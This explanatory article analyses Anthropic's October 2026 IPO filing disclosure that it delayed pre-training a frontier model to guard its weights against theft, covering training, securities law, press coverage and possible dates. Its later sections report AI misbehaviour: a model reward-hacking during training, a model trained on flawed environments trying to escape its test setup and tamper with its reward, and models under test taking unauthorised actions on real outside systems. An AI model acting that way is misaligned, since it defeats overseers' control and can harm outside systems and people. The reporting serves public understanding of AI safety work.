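# The Training Delay Anthropic Disclosed in Its October 2026 IPO Filing

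## Background: training a frontier model and filing for an IPO

In October 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft. Pre-training is the first and longest stage in making a model. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. A US company files an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, before it first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO).

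### How a company makes a frontier model

A language model such as Claude is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers that define the function. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and nearly all of the model's abilities are stored in them. The code that runs them is short by comparison, and competent engineers could rewrite it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model outside the company's control and train away its refusals. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, about the capacity of one portable hard drive.

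At the start of pre-training, the weights are random and the model's output is noise. The training software feeds in a batch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software then computes the error, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly that way. A large run repeats this cycle with new batches hundreds of thousands of times or more, over trillions of tokens.

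Frontier models are those at or near the most capable level of their time, and training one can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to the prospectus as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). No single chip could hold such a model, let alone train it, so companies spread the work over a cluster of tens of thousands of specialised chips. A very fast network connects the chips because they must pool their results at every step before any can continue.

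Hardware fails often in a cluster of that size, and one failure can crash the whole run. Engineers therefore set the software to save a copy of the run at short intervals, often several times a day. Each copy, called a checkpoint, holds the weights at that moment and whatever else the software needs to continue training. After a crash, the run resumes from the last checkpoint instead of starting over. So copies of the weights exist from the first days of pre-training, usually months before the public hears of the model. Early checkpoints are worth much less than late ones, because a model that has seen a small part of its data is far weaker than the finished one. But their value rises throughout the run, and the weights can be worth stealing before the model is released.

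The result is the base model, which continues text fluently and has absorbed a great deal about the world, but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may respond with more questions instead of an answer. Companies usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning (RL). In this stage, the model is trained in RL environments, each of which is a task setting with a scoring rule. For example, an environment might contain a copy of a software project with a bug in it and a set of tests that pass once the bug is gone. The model makes many attempts, and the software scores them and adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.

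Testing continues throughout and increases towards the end. Staff and outside evaluators measure what the model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and look for bad behaviour such as deception or cheating on tasks. At release the company loads the model onto its servers and lets customers send it text. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, but every data centre that serves the model has a copy.

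In practice, these stages overlap. One base model can yield several products over a year or more, and while some teams run RL on it, others prepare to pre-train its successor.

### A late start and an interrupted run

Because the stages overlap, a company can postpone its next pre-training run and continue its other work. A month after the filing, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further postponement, moving pre-training of the company's next frontier model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this did not affect the availability of the current Claude models. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that other research and development could continue.

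Stopping a run that has already started is different, most clearly in the computing bill. AI companies reserve capacity long in advance and generally have to pay for it whether or not they use it. Anthropic's leases and other deals commit it to spending $70 billion on computing power and infrastructure within 12 months, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). That is about $190 million a day for the whole company, and the share that goes to any one training run is unpublished.

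A company that decides in advance to delay a training run can use the chips for other work, such as serving paying customers, running RL on existing models, or doing the small experiments that inform a big run. It still loses the best use of the chips for a few weeks. If a run stops without warning, however, a cluster set up for one enormous job falls idle within the hour. Managers then have to either reassign the machines, which takes time to do and to reverse, or keep them idle in the hope of resuming soon.

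Postponing the start of a training run loses no progress, and until the run begins, a thief can take plans and code but no weights of the new model. Interrupting a run leaves its checkpoints on disk. Engineers can resume from the last one and lose perhaps a few hours of computation, but if they stopped because of a fault in the training itself, they may have to go back to an older checkpoint and discard everything since. The checkpoints also need guarding during the stop, so a company that halts a run because its security is too weak still has a half-finished model to protect unless it deletes it.

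The effect on the release date is harder to estimate. Other things being equal, starting a month late means finishing a month late, but the delay can be shorter if the team uses the wait to improve its data and methods, new chips arrive in the meantime, or the company hurries the later stages. It could even hurry the safety tests to recover time spent on security, though that would be an odd choice. A stop in mid-run delays the release by its own length plus the time to restart, and leaves less time to catch up. If the stop comes late, during RL or testing, it delays a release that customers may already be counting on.

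Outsiders can rarely observe either event. A late start is probably harder to detect, because it is late only relative to an internal schedule.

### The S-1 and its risk factors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, and it filed the public version on 26 October. It priced the shares at $83 each. They began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

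During the confidential stage, the SEC's staff can comment on the draft and the company can revise it before competitors and journalists see it. The company can also still back out. In its June notice, Anthropic said the draft gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions.

Even the public version has a blank share price on its cover and a warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Anthropic could not sell shares until the registration statement took effect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the AI industry, expected the next amendment to add the price and the third-quarter results. The company had little choice about adding the results, because the accounts to 30 June would go stale on 12 November, as FutureSearch calculated on its forecasting page *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering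 (IPO)?*. Because the SEC had reviewed the draft confidentially, the company also could not begin its roadshow, the round of sales meetings with investors, before 10 November.

Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October, but the delay began earlier. The SEC did not vouch for the filing. The cover of the prospectus, the part of the S-1 meant for investors, carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

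Anthropic's prospectus includes a long section of risk factors, starting on page 26, which warns of things that could harm the business. An SEC regulation, Item 105, calls for a discussion of the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky, according to the National Law Review's reprint. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the total mix of information available. The company must write the section in plain English and put it directly after the prospectus summary, if there is one, according to FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*.

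The SEC says it wants companies to focus on the risks that reasonable investors would care about. Companies warn of nearly everything, however, partly because a warning given before the sale helps them defend themselves if the price later falls. Mowshowitz calls S-1s "mostly repetitious boilerplate", but insists that the important parts still matter. JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* reports that the SEC's chairman and another senior official also consider risk factors excessively long and defensive. They suggested shortening them through standardised baseline risks or safe harbors (rules that shield a company from liability if it meets their terms).

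A company's warning that something may happen is therefore weak evidence that its managers expect it. Reports of past events in the same pages deserve more attention.

### Why a past event stands among the warnings

Risk factors mostly describe things that could happen, but Anthropic had already delayed the training. The filing includes the delay among its risk factors because US securities law can treat a warning as misleading if it presents a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

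The general rule for registration statements is Rule 408(a) (eCFR, *§ 230.408 Additional information*). Beyond the items that the forms expressly require, a company must add any material information needed to keep its required statements from being misleading in the circumstances in which it makes them. Section 11 of the Securities Act (U.S. Code, *§ 77k. Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*) lets people who acquired the shares sue everyone who signed the registration statement, and every director. They can do so if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading.

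Neither text mentions hypothetical risks. That part comes from the courts. One example is *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, an opinion Judge Ikuta (2021) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Anthropic's home state of California. According to the complaint, Google investigators discovered in the spring of 2018 that a bug in the Google+ social network had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers for three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would bring immediate interest from regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports that did not mention the bug. In them, Alphabet referred investors to the risk factors in its last annual report, which warned of what might follow if its security failed, and said those risk factors had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal*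 revealed the bug that October, the share price fell, and the State of Rhode Island sued on behalf of a pension fund.

A lower court dismissed the suit. The Ninth Circuit revived the claims about the two quarterly reports, holding that a company can mislead reasonable investors if it describes only "as-yet-unrealized risks and contingencies" when it knows that some of them have already occurred. Alphabet argued that Google had fixed the bug before the reports were filed. Ikuta rejected this because, for a business built on trust, fixing the bug did not undo three years of exposure. On that reasoning, an episode's end does not by itself excuse a company from mentioning it.

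Ikuta also cited a case with the opposite outcome. In *Wochos v. Tesla*, decided earlier in 2021, the same court rejected a similar complaint because Tesla had warned of future challenges and acknowledged that it had already faced similar ones. A prospectus that warns of a risk should therefore also say if that risk has already occurred.

The *Alphabet* ruling decided only whether the suit could proceed, so the court took the complaint's plausible allegations as true and did not find that Alphabet had deceived anyone. The case also concerned quarterly reports and the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, rather than an S-1. The key phrase in Rule 10b-5 is nearly identical to the one in Rule 408(a), however. In an unpublished 2015 decision, the Sixth Circuit held that a statement about future harms generally would not mislead an investor about a company's present state, a view that Ikuta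 expressly declined to follow.

Anthropic warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors, according to EconoTimes's summary of the passage. If it had said only that, after holding back a frontier model for more than a month because of such a measure, a disappointed shareholder could have used Rhode Island's argument. Mentioning the delay makes that argument much harder to sustain.

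It is less clear that the law strictly required Anthropic to mention the delay. Ikuta, citing the Supreme Court, notes that companies have no general duty to disclose every material fact. A month's wait on one training run may not have been material for a company of Anthropic's size. Careful lawyers would probably have included it anyway, so its place among the risk factors does not show whether Anthropic's managers saw the delay as a setback to admit or as something to be proud of.

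## What the filing says about the delay, and how the press reported it

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier base model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft. Two outlets described the passage in some detail without quoting it: Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), published on the day of the filing, and EconoTimes on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. Both are small outlets, but their accounts, published more than three weeks apart, agree on the stage of training, the kind of model, the length of the delay and weight theft as the reason. EconoTimes specifies that the model was a base model. Radar Digital reports a second purpose, protecting Anthropic's intellectual property, and adds that the company considered the improvements necessary.

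Besides model weights, an AI company's intellectual property includes its training code, its methods for preparing data and many small findings about what works. A late start doesn't protect the code, methods or findings, so Anthropic probably held back this step to protect the weights.

EconoTimes wrote that Anthropic delayed "pre-training a new frontier base model", which in ordinary English means that the training began later than planned. "Delayed" could also describe a run that stopped halfway, but a company that had stopped a run would more naturally say that it had paused it or delayed finishing it. Neither outlet mentions a run already under way, or a restart.

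The delay was much more likely a postponed start than an interruption. The one word that suggests an interruption comes from Radar Digital, which reports a general warning in the prospectus that security-related "interruptions" may delay revenue and harm Anthropic's competitive position. But that warning is about what may happen in future, and the word may not be Anthropic's. Radar Digital also publishes in Portuguese and Spanish, and its English article is probably a translation, because it begins "A Anthropic filed", with the Portuguese for "the" left in.

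Neither outlet gives the heading of the risk factor that contains the passage. Radar Digital follows the delay with the warning about interruptions, and EconoTimes follows it with the warning that safety measures may slow Anthropic's progress. If both kept to the order of the prospectus, Anthropic gave the delay as an example of how safety measures can hurt the business, rather than in a passage about hackers. The order is only weak evidence, since journalists rearrange what they read.

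### What the filing leaves out

According to Radar Digital, Anthropic did not say when the delay happened, which model it affected or whether it changed the launch schedule.

The filing is also vague about the delay's length, since "more than a month" sets a minimum but no maximum. But people do not usually say "more than a month" when they mean four months, and Rule 408(a) gave Anthropic's lawyers a reason not to use the phrase for a much longer delay. Five to eight weeks seems a fair guess.

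The filing calls the delayed model "new" but doesn't name it, and "new" only means new at the time. The model could be the basis of a Claude that customers were already using by October, or it could still have been in training when Anthropic filed. If outsiders knew which model it was, they could compare its release date with the company's usual release schedule and look for a gap. Anthropic may not have had a public name to give, since it names its products and not the base models behind them.

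The missing date is the more serious gap. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the delay came before or after the security incidents the filing also reports, which of Anthropic's published safety commitments applied at the time, or how long the company had been training models behind the defences it then decided to improve.

The delay may have pushed the launch back by more than a month, or not at all if the team made up the time. An investor estimating any lost revenue would have only the general warning to work from.

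Anthropic may have had ordinary reasons for saying so little. A name and a date would help competitors work out its product plans. Thieves could also learn from a date when the company thought its protection too weak for its next model, and they might infer something about the models it already had. But a company that wanted credit for caution without awkward questions would have written much the same thing. Neither outlet reports whom Anthropic was worried about, which matters because a foreign intelligence service, a dishonest employee and a misbehaving AI system call for different defences.

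### From the September draft to the final prospectus

Figures from the prospectus reached the press about four weeks before Anthropic published it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), dated 29 September, reported revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for 2025 and $11.5 billion for a single later quarter. Its headline and summary are about money. On 26 October, Radar Digital presented the delay as something the newly public document had revealed. Mowshowitz wrote of the same document, "The full text is finally here". The September articles had probably not made the delay widely known, if they mentioned it at all.

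Anthropic filed Amendment No. 1 to the filing on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amendment mainly as an update of the accounts. The new third-quarter figures included revenue of just under $17 billion. Anthropic also added a statement to the risk factors that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published policy on which safeguards go with which model capabilities. The policy calls the threshold "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

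Since the risk factors changed between versions, Anthropic could have altered the passage on the delay as well. It probably kept the substance, because EconoTimes's account of 19 November matches what Radar Digital had reported from the first version. EconoTimes does not identify the version it used, but its companion article from the same day gives revenue for nine months, which Anthropic first included in the November amendment. The companion article also puts committed infrastructure spending at $900.9 billion, compared with $895.4 billion in the amendment, so EconoTimes apparently had an even later version.

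Removing the passage would also have been an odd legal decision. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay publicly by the time the registration statement took effect. Deleting the passage would have given up the legal protection of having warned investors, and the delay would still have been public knowledge.

### What the press made of it

The delay was a minor item in most of the coverage. Anthropic (2026) did not mention it in its own announcement, which gives little more than the stock symbol, the exchange and two banks' addresses. Companies keep such notices brief because securities law restricts what they can say about an offering outside the prospectus.

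The first news reports appeared too soon for anyone to have read the roughly 300-page filing. Fox Business published *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (Revell, 2026) at 9:13 a.m. New York time, nine minutes after the time stamp on Anthropic's announcement. Its summary is about the company's finances. AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) followed about an hour later, and its summary also covers Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration and the danger of AI systems acting on their own.

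Reporters found much more dramatic material in the risk factors than a late training run. That afternoon in *Fortune*, Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) picked out five risks from about 94 pages of them, starting with Anthropic's models going rogue and then its dispute with the Pentagon. The headline also mentions Dario Amodei's reputation. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) has "existential risk to humanity" directly under the headline. CBS News ran at least two reports. The summary of *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance* describes the company as "barreling ahead" despite concerns about rogue AI, and *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert who said, "This is not an ordinary technology risk."

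None of these headlines or summaries mentions the delay. Mowshowitz read the filing closely, with a particular interest in safety, but did not include the delay among his ten main takeaways. Four days after the filing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) led with possible harm to people and costs to the company. Its reporter, Elias Mercer, did not headline the delay until the day the shares began trading.

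Three outlets led with the delay, each in a different context. In November EconoTimes used the word "delayed", gave theft of model weights as the reason and treated the episode as a matter of corporate responsibility. The article then covers the directors' duty to weigh the public benefit against profit, Amodei's September essay on building AI with safeguards, and an opinion piece on the civic duties of scientists that he published in a student newspaper in 2003. It does not mention the security incidents.

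Radar Digital also used the word "delay" and gave weight theft as the reason. It then reported the security incidents under a separate subheading, so readers who reached it could see that the delay and the incidents were separate disclosures.

The third was Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which appeared early in the afternoon, New York time. The newspaper used "pause" in the headline and summary and gave no reason for it in either. The photo description has "AI training delays", so the staff seem to have treated the two words as interchangeable. "Month-long" is also a small error, because it turns a minimum into an exact figure and makes the delay sound shorter than Anthropic had said.

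### How "pause" tied the delay to the security incidents

The full Hindustan Times headline adds that the failures involved four AI models. Someone who read only the headline could reasonably conclude that four of Anthropic's models had misbehaved and that the company had stopped training for a month in response. Both halves of the headline refer to something real, but Anthropic did not present one as the cause of the other.

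Radar Digital reports that, in the incidents, four models gained access to outside computer systems during security tests because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic responded by suspending some cybersecurity evaluations and temporarily interrupting the riskier RL environments. It said the training delay had a different purpose, to prevent theft of the model weights.

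The word "pause" was especially confusing because it accurately described the RL work, where environments were running and then stopped, but poorly described a postponed start.

Readers had also seen the word "pause" in earlier news reports. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) appeared on 1 September, eight weeks before the filing. A day later, Fortune (2026) referred to "recent training pauses from Anthropic and OpenAI" and reported that some people in the industry attributed them to an open letter. In the letter, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier development if necessary. By late October, anyone following the news had seen two explanations for a training pause at Anthropic, both different from the one in the filing.

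The choice of words was already a sensitive subject. Axios noted that the companies had settled on "pacing", which it called a "more anodyne" term. In this case "pause" was less accurate than the company's word, "delay", but a journalist might have thought it was plainer, given the companies' preference for a milder term.

The incidents and the delay could still be related. The summer's embarrassing security failures could have pushed Anthropic's managers to look harder at all their defences, including those around the weights. The link could also be technical. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in the filing that misaligned models (those pursuing aims their makers did not intend) could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems" when staff use them internally. A thief could exploit such a vulnerability. Both explanations are speculative, though. Neither Radar Digital nor EconoTimes reports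 that Anthropic connected the incidents to the delay, and because the date of the delay is unknown, it is unclear which came first.

Readers could also confuse the delay disclosed in October with the further postponement that Amodei announced on 30 November. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the Associated Press report by Ortutay (2026), uses the word "delays", which also fits the October disclosure, and both events concern pre-training and involve protecting the weights. But Amodei gave dates for the postponement and a length of at least six weeks. Rojas reports that he also gave a reason that is absent from the accounts of the filing, which was to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic had reported the earlier delay as a past event five weeks before his announcement.

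Amodei said that no specific security incident caused the later postponement, which was decided in November. His statement does not settle whether one caused the delay disclosed in the filing.

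## Other pauses in 2026, and when the delay may have happened

Anthropic paused its work several times in 2026. It described these pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a blog post about its response to a series of security incidents, published on 31 August, eight weeks before the filing. The post does not mention a postponed pre-training run, but it gives rough dates, lengths and reasons for the other pauses. Since the filing gives no date for the delay, these details are the best clues to when it happened.

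| When | What stopped | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | RL on Claude Mythos Preview | Three days of training undone | The model was learning to game its rewards |
| April | Changes to RL environments | About a month | Faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could check them |
| Early April to early summer | Most new product features and some research | Until each team met its exit criteria | To harden the company's security |
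| Summer, after the incidents | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Briefly for Anthropic's own; outside ones had resumed by 31 August | Models had reached real outside systems during tests |
| Summer, after the incidents | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | To add real-time monitoring and stronger isolation |

Anthropic says in the filing that it delayed training to make the weights harder to steal. Only the security drive that began in early April had the same purpose. The other stops involved RL or testing, and Anthropic made them because models were misbehaving or it feared they would.

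### Stops in reinforcement learning and testing

In February Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview with RL. A month later a spokesperson called it the most capable model the company had built, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026). Staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also piling on disclaimers, which earned it a reward meant to encourage honesty. Both are signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task as intended. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

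By spring Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could vet them. Software flagged the suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each one, and the backlog grew. The company also discovered that in a fraction of its runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

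In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software while the owners of the environments tested and repaired them. They flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and reinstated these only after fixing them. The freeze applied to changes to the environments, so RL itself may have continued. The checks missed some problems because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

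Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments that allowed cheating, to find out what such faults can do. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, tampered with its own reward function, and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The original model and several public Claude models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations. That supports Anthropic's view that faulty environments contribute to dangerous behaviour, though the company doesn't think they are the only cause.

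On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models under test had reached real outside systems because a partner had misconfigured the test environment. Radar Digital, citing the filing, reports that the unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

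Anthropic's preliminary diagnosis was that the models had been told their surroundings were simulated and may have discounted evidence to the contrary, and that they would take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave the test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a version of the classifier for training, modified so that models would have no incentive to learn to evade it. Anthropic confirmed in a statement to Axios that the pauses in training were meant to allow time for monitoring and stronger isolation.

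Some press accounts made these pauses sound larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks". Anthropic had described a pause in certain RL environments, so pre-training and lower-risk RL could have continued.

### The spring security drive

The security drive began in early April, when Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to harden its defences, ahead of other work where necessary. Anthropic gave three reasons: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company's use of autonomous AI agents had outgrown its access controls and monitoring, and it was adding infrastructure so fast that security had to grow too.

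The drive also came shortly after an embarrassing leak. On 26 March Nolan revealed that nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog had been publicly accessible, including the draft announcement of Mythos. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software. The leak exposed no weights, and Anthropic did not mention it among the reasons for the drive, but it may have helped the security team argue its case.

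About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated out of pre-training and RL to work on security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

Several of the changes relate directly to weight theft. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so that someone who got into one would still struggle to send out a file as large as a frontier model. It required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. Anthropic also strengthened the isolated environments in which its jobs run, retired old configurations, and expanded monitoring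 of individual machines.

The drive missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that is where the July incidents occurred.

### The case for April to early summer

The delay described in the filing fits easily into this period. The purpose is the same, and Anthropic had taken some of its pre-training researchers off their usual work. It is also easier to cut off outbound traffic and tighten access across a cluster before a huge training job starts than during one. If Anthropic had planned to start a run in early April and delayed it by five to eight weeks, the run would have started between mid-May and early June, around when teams were beginning to meet their exit criteria.

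Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals with a log of changes, shows similar priorities. The company had planned to finish the first phase of its "moonshot" security research by 15 May. That phase included work on an isolated research environment with extreme protections. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September to free resources for general hardening, including protection of the weights and the training process. Anthropic may have been willing to postpone a training run for the same reason.

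Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from its models, also covers an incident from April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how an outside tip that month led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had used its models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took any weights, so this was a different kind of failure from the one the delay was meant to prevent, but it is a reason Anthropic might have worried about access that spring.

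The main objection is that the August post doesn't mention the delay. In that post, Anthropic discussed pacing within a company, which it defined as "a series of decisions that prioritize safety over speed". A month's delay to protect the weights would have been a clear example. Anthropic included a three-day rollback, so it is odd that it would leave out a delay at least ten times as long.

Anthropic may have had reasons to leave out the delay. The rollback involved a model the public already knew about, while disclosing a postponed run could have helped competitors predict when an unannounced model would arrive. Anthropic had also submitted its confidential draft S-1 in June, and its lawyers may have preferred to disclose anything that affected the business in the prospectus first. The company also introduced its security measures as only "some of what we've implemented". These explanations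 make the omission less surprising, but it is still evidence against the delay having happened before September.

The roadmap doesn't list a postponed run either, but that is much weaker evidence because the roadmap tracks safety goals rather than training schedules, and Anthropic redacts the public version. The full version goes to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors.

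### An earlier date

The delay could have happened before April, or before 2026, since the filing gives no earliest date. In the roadmap, Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy helped it coordinate work on its ASL-3 protections. These safeguards apply to models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and they include security controls against the theft of model weights. Anthropic could have delayed a training run until some of these protections were ready, but nothing in the roadmap indicates that it did.

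The reasons for the April drive make an earlier date for the delay less likely. By April, Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was such an attractive target. If it had already postponed the pre-training of Mythos to protect the weights, it would be strange for it to need an emergency effort soon after the training ended. Anthropic could have made one round of improvements and then found them inadequate, but that assumes two separate efforts when one would explain the evidence.

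The August post is also a problem for this date, because Anthropic was evidently willing to discuss the past in it. Anthropic went back to February for its example of the rollback, and mentioned work on monitoring RL since Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much older model.

### A date after July

The same objection applies to a delay in August, because Anthropic published its post on the last day of the month. The July incidents also gave Anthropic less reason to delay pre-training than one might expect, because they took place in a partner's environment and Anthropic said its internal security had not contributed to them. But it concluded that better security was even more urgent than it had believed, and promised to redouble its efforts.

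Anthropic was not slowing development broadly in mid-August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A general halt at that time is therefore unlikely, but a single training run could still have been postponed.

September and October are more plausible. A decision made after 31 August would have come too late to appear in the post, and the eight weeks between the post and the filing were long enough for a delay of more than a month to begin and end. Anthropic was also reassigning staff again. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported on 30 November that in recent months the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, this time indefinitely. Most came from the RL and pre-training teams and from inference, the work of running finished models.

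In September, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). This is little evidence about the delay, because a model near release has already been through pre-training, and Anthropic could have released it quickly while delaying its successor's training.

The remaining possibility is that the delay disclosed in the filing is the postponement that Amodei announced on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the postponement as one of several voluntary steps. The passage, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), closely resembles the accounts of the filing. Amodei's "at least six weeks" is consistent with "more than a month", and the first reason he gives is the security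 of the weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

The dates make it hard to match this postponement to the delay in the filing. The run was originally due to start in November, and Radar Digital reported a delay in the past tense on 26 October. If Anthropic decided on the postponement in November, it can't be the one in the filing. But the decision may have come earlier. Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had "at that time", which would also fit a decision made in October. Anthropic could then have told investors that it had delayed a run, in the sense that it had already changed the schedule.

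Two details count against this. The accounts of the filing don't mention Amodei's second reason, alignment. He also presented the postponement as news, although readers of the prospectus would already have known about it. Neither detail is decisive, because a risk factor about weight theft might include only the relevant reason, and chief executives often announce things that are already public.

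All this is inference, and no published source confirms any of these dates. The best guess is April to early summer, at somewhat less than even odds. There is perhaps a one in four chance that the filing and Amodei were describing the same postponement. The remaining probability is split between a separate delay in late summer or autumn and one before April.

If the delay happened in spring, it came before the July disclosures and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, so neither could have caused it. A delay in September or October could have been a response to both.

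### Which model it could have been

The date limits which model Anthropic could have delayed. Mythos Preview was already in reinforcement learning in February, and Nolan found in the leaked draft that the model's training was complete by 26 March. Its pre-training must therefore have ended before the security drive began. Anthropic could have delayed it only if the delay came before 2026 or very early that year.

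Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are almost as hard to fit into a spring delay. They have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards for general release. The UK institute had tested Mythos 5 by 4 August. If Anthropic had postponed Mythos 5's pre-training from early April by more than a month, it would have had about 12 weeks at most for pre-training, RL and the first tests, which would be remarkably fast for a model of this size.

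These models are better candidates if the delay came earlier. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* gives the impression, based on using Fable rather than on inside information, that the model came from a new pre-training run and was the first of a new generation. Fable may also share a base model with Mythos Preview.

Mowshowitz also mentions Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Judging by their numbers, the first two seem to be further-trained versions of an older base, although Anthropic's numbering doesn't reliably show how it builds its models. Opus 5 could have a new base. But in the leaked draft Anthropic placed Mythos in a larger and more capable tier than Opus, so a new Opus base would fit EconoTimes's description of a "frontier base model" less well. Customers were already using Opus 5 in the third quarter, which leaves little time for a run that began in May or June.

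"Model 2" is a stronger candidate. Anthropic's August Risk Report uses this name for an internal model that the company had no plans to release. According to Axios, it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. If it had its own base model and the delay ended in mid-May, Anthropic would have had about 13 weeks to train it before the news coverage of 14 August. That is still little time, though an internal model doesn't need all the preparation that a public launch does. Anthropic would have had another month for the model it was considering for release in September. That model could be Model 2 under a public name.

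If the run began in early June and took two or three months, pre-training would have ended in August or September, with RL and testing still to come. So if the delay happened in the spring, the delayed model had most likely not been released when Anthropic filed. If the delay happened in September or October, the model was almost certainly still unreleased, because even a run that started the day after a five-week delay would have been going for only about three weeks by 26 October.

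If the filing and Amodei were describing the same delay, the delayed model did not yet exist when the filing appeared, and its pre-training would begin in January at the earliest. The model could also have been delayed twice, first in the period covered by the filing and again from November to January. In that case, Amodei's figure of at least six weeks would cover only the second delay.

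## Anthropic's case: protect the weights before training begins

Anthropic gave investors a reason for the delay but, judging by press accounts, did not argue for it at length. Much of the argument is in its other publications, and the rest follows from how models work.

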